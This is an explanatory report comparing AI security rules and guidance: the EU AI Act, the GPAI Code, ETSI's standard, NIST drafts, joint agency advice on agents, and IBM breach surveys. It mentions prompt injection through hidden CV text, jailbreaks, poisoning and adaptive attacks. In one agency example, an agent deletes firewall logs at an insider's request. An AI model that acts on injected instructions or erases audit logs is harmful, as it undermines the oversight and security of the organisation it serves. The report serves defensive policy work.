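Under the main laws and standards on AI security, organisations should assess threats, restrict access and make their systems resistant to attack, but none of these documents sets a measurable limit such as a maximum attack success rate. They are most specific about access control and least specific about adversarial training. The European Union's binding rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Weak survey evidence suggests that many organisations do not yet have basic access controls on their AI.

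### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires providers of these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the systems' lives. According to the European Commission's summary page, *Article 15*, providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

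Article 15 also lists attacks and weaknesses. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The Act's list doesn't name prompt injection, but its broad wording on adversarial examples probably covers it. David C's recruitment system, which a candidate fooled with hidden text in a CV, would be high-risk because it helps an employer choose staff. Its provider would therefore have to consider such attacks, but could choose between training the model to resist them, filtering the CVs and limiting which decisions depend on the model's score.

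The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do, to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A provider could make progress on robustness in the legal sense by testing the recruitment system on misspelt and badly scanned CVs, without trying any attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. try to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research and identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions. They also hope to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15 calls for.

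The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in products such as medical devices.

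The retailer's email assistant probably isn't high-risk, because ordinary customer support isn't among the uses the Act lists. But if the retailer has customers in the EU, data protection law already requires it to keep their personal data secure.

### The EU's rules for the largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers have had to evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses (adversarial testing). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't explicitly require providers to train the models on the attacks used in testing.

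The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary and Meta declined, but Article 55 also binds providers that haven't signed.

Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to write down which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that no state supports. This is the start of a threat model, though it doesn't specify a budget for each attacker as RAND's security levels do. The companies also agree to protect unreleased weights by encrypting them, limiting and monitoring access, vetting staff and having outsiders test the security. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

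The Code is less specific about making the model itself resistant to manipulation. Signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away. The Code lists training a model to refuse certain requests as one option, but does not specify how strong the test attacks should be or how often a safeguard may fail.

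### A European standard for AI security

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is a voluntary standard that covers all kinds of AI systems, from design to disposal. It separates what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard built on a code of practice from the British government and on guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA.

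The retailer would count as both a developer, because it adapted a model, and a system operator, because it runs one. To comply, it would have to:

- analyse the threats to the assistant, and do so again whenever it adds or changes a setting;
- rerun evaluations on the open-weight model before using it;
- give the assistant only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function;
- keep development in a separate environment, under the principle of least privilege;
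- log what the assistant and its users do.

A developer that offers its model to outsiders through an interface must also apply controls against attacks through that interface, for example by limiting the rate of queries. ETSI says threat modelling should cover threats such as poisoning and two attacks that extract information about the training data. The standard mentions prompt injection, the most urgent threat to the retailer, in its introduction but not among these examples, so a team that treated the examples as a complete list would miss it.

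ETSI's standard doesn't mention adversarial training. It requires more generally that organisations ensure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current chatbot would meet this requirement if it were read literally, since the UK AI Security Institute has successfully attacked every system it has tested. ETSI presumably doesn't intend that reading, because it accepts elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies.

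National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. The Estonian body, EVS (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for it, so a company that follows the standard can't assume that it has met Article 15.

### NIST's unfinished guidelines

NIST is working on two sets of voluntary guidelines. The first adapts its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. In each set of adaptations, called an overlay, NIST will identify the controls that matter most for one kind of use. It plans five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The catalogue already includes least privilege and threat modelling, but not adversarial training.

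NIST has made slow progress on its control overlays for AI systems. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI from January 2026, but no full draft of any overlay. The page was last updated on 20 October 2026, when the name was changed because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

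The second project applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and its page for the renamed project, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

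### Official advice on agents

In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which recommends all three defences. It advises operators to model threats using up-to-date catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's. It advises developers to create adversarial training examples that resemble real situations and to concentrate on inputs that leave the agent uncertain. It doesn't specify how many examples to use, how to generate strong ones or what result to aim for.

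The agencies go into much more detail on access. They say each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and a central service should check its authorisation for every request, since permissions checked only when the agent starts can go out of date. They also say agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions or decide which of their actions need human approval.

In one of the agencies' examples, an agent installs software updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have revealed an attack. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

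The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would be hard to follow, because it seems to rule out an email assistant with access to customer records. The retailer could start with an assistant that drafts answers to general questions and has no database access, then extend its permissions gradually, as the agencies recommend. They also suggest having agents approve one another's actions when the stakes are moderate. This may add little protection if the agents run on the same model, because an injection that works on one could work on the others.

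| Document | Status | Threat modelling | Adversarial training | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Lists attacks to consider | Not named; measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | Not named; measures against attacks on confidentiality |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Article binding since August 2025; Code voluntary | Signatories name the attackers to stop | Not required; safeguards must resist attack | Detailed for unreleased weights |
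| ETSI standard | Final, voluntary | Required, with regular reviews recommended | Not named; systems must withstand attacks | Least privilege, interface controls, separate environments |
| NIST overlays | No full draft | In the underlying catalogue | Not in the catalogue | In the catalogue, in detail |
| NIST profile | Preliminary draft | Underlying framework covers identifying threats | Not in the framework | Framework includes least privilege |
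| Joint advice on agents | Final, voluntary | Recommended, with named catalogues | Recommended, without a method or target | Very detailed |

### Why there is no threshold, and what an auditor can check

None of these documents sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum robust accuracy. The 10²⁵ figure in the AI Act determines which models the duties cover, and doesn't measure how well a model resists attack.

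Companies could easily meet a legal limit by using a weak test. Meta-SecAlign, for example, would have met a 5% limit in a standard test, but adaptive attacks later defeated it almost every time. To be useful, a limit would have to specify the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the tasks, and regulators would have to update the attacks as better ones appeared. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that existing evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation nearly impossible. Without a limit, however, each company decides how much resistance is "appropriate", and one in a hurry has a reason to choose an easy test.

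An auditor can still check whether a company has tested and documented its system. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A "yes" to the second question shows that the provider ran tests but not how thorough they were, since a test with ten old jailbreaks would count as much as one with thousands of adaptive attacks.

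Access control is easier to audit because the auditor can test it directly. At the retailer, an auditor could rerun the access tests in the threat model and compare the assistant's permissions with its tasks. The auditor could also check whether the threat model has been reviewed since the system last changed. The results of adversarial training need more judgement. The auditor should ask how strong the test attacks were and how much ordinary work the model still completed. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that organisations use independent testers with relevant skills.

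### What surveys show about practice

The most widely reported figures come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, published with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The latest edition covers 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked "proper AI access controls". Only 40% of all the organisations said they used access controls on AI models and data. The year before, IBM (2025) reported that 13% had suffered an AI-related breach and that 97% of those lacked proper controls. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* gives the 2025 sample as 600 organisations, so the 97% figure is based on fewer than 80 of them.

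The 92% figure sounds like strong evidence that missing controls lead to breaches, but it needs a comparison. If 60% of all the organisations lacked controls, and so did 92% of the fifth with an AI-related breach, then the share among the rest was about

(0.60 − 0.20 × 0.92) / 0.80 = 52%.

The gap between 92% and 52% doesn't necessarily show that access controls help. The two figures may come from differently worded questions, and an organisation can have controls that it doesn't consider "proper". Someone whose AI system has just been attacked is also likely to say that its controls were inadequate. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* makes a similar point about the study's cost figures. Organisations with good identity and access management had breaches that cost about $226,000 less than average, but the study measures each factor in isolation and doesn't establish what caused the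 difference.

The sample also excludes organisations that avoided a breach, so these percentages don't describe companies in general. IBM sells security products, including some for protecting AI, so it benefits if readers conclude they need more of them. The increase in AI-related breaches from 13% to about 20% could reflect more attacks, wider use of AI, better detection or a different set of respondents.

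IBM's findings on the causes of AI-related breaches are more useful for setting priorities. Common causes included compromised interfaces to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. Organisations that used open-source AI had incidents about as often as those that bought it from a supplier. This suggests that a typical company should fix the ordinary software around its model early on. Adversarial training can't fix those weaknesses. Attacks on the model itself could still be expensive. Breaches involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

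More than half of the organisations told IBM they planned to invest in AI security and governance after their breach, but plans made just after an attack may be dropped at the next budget. IBM's summary gives no figures for how many organisations model threats to their AI or test it against attacks, so it can't show whether those with access controls chose them to match the attackers they face.
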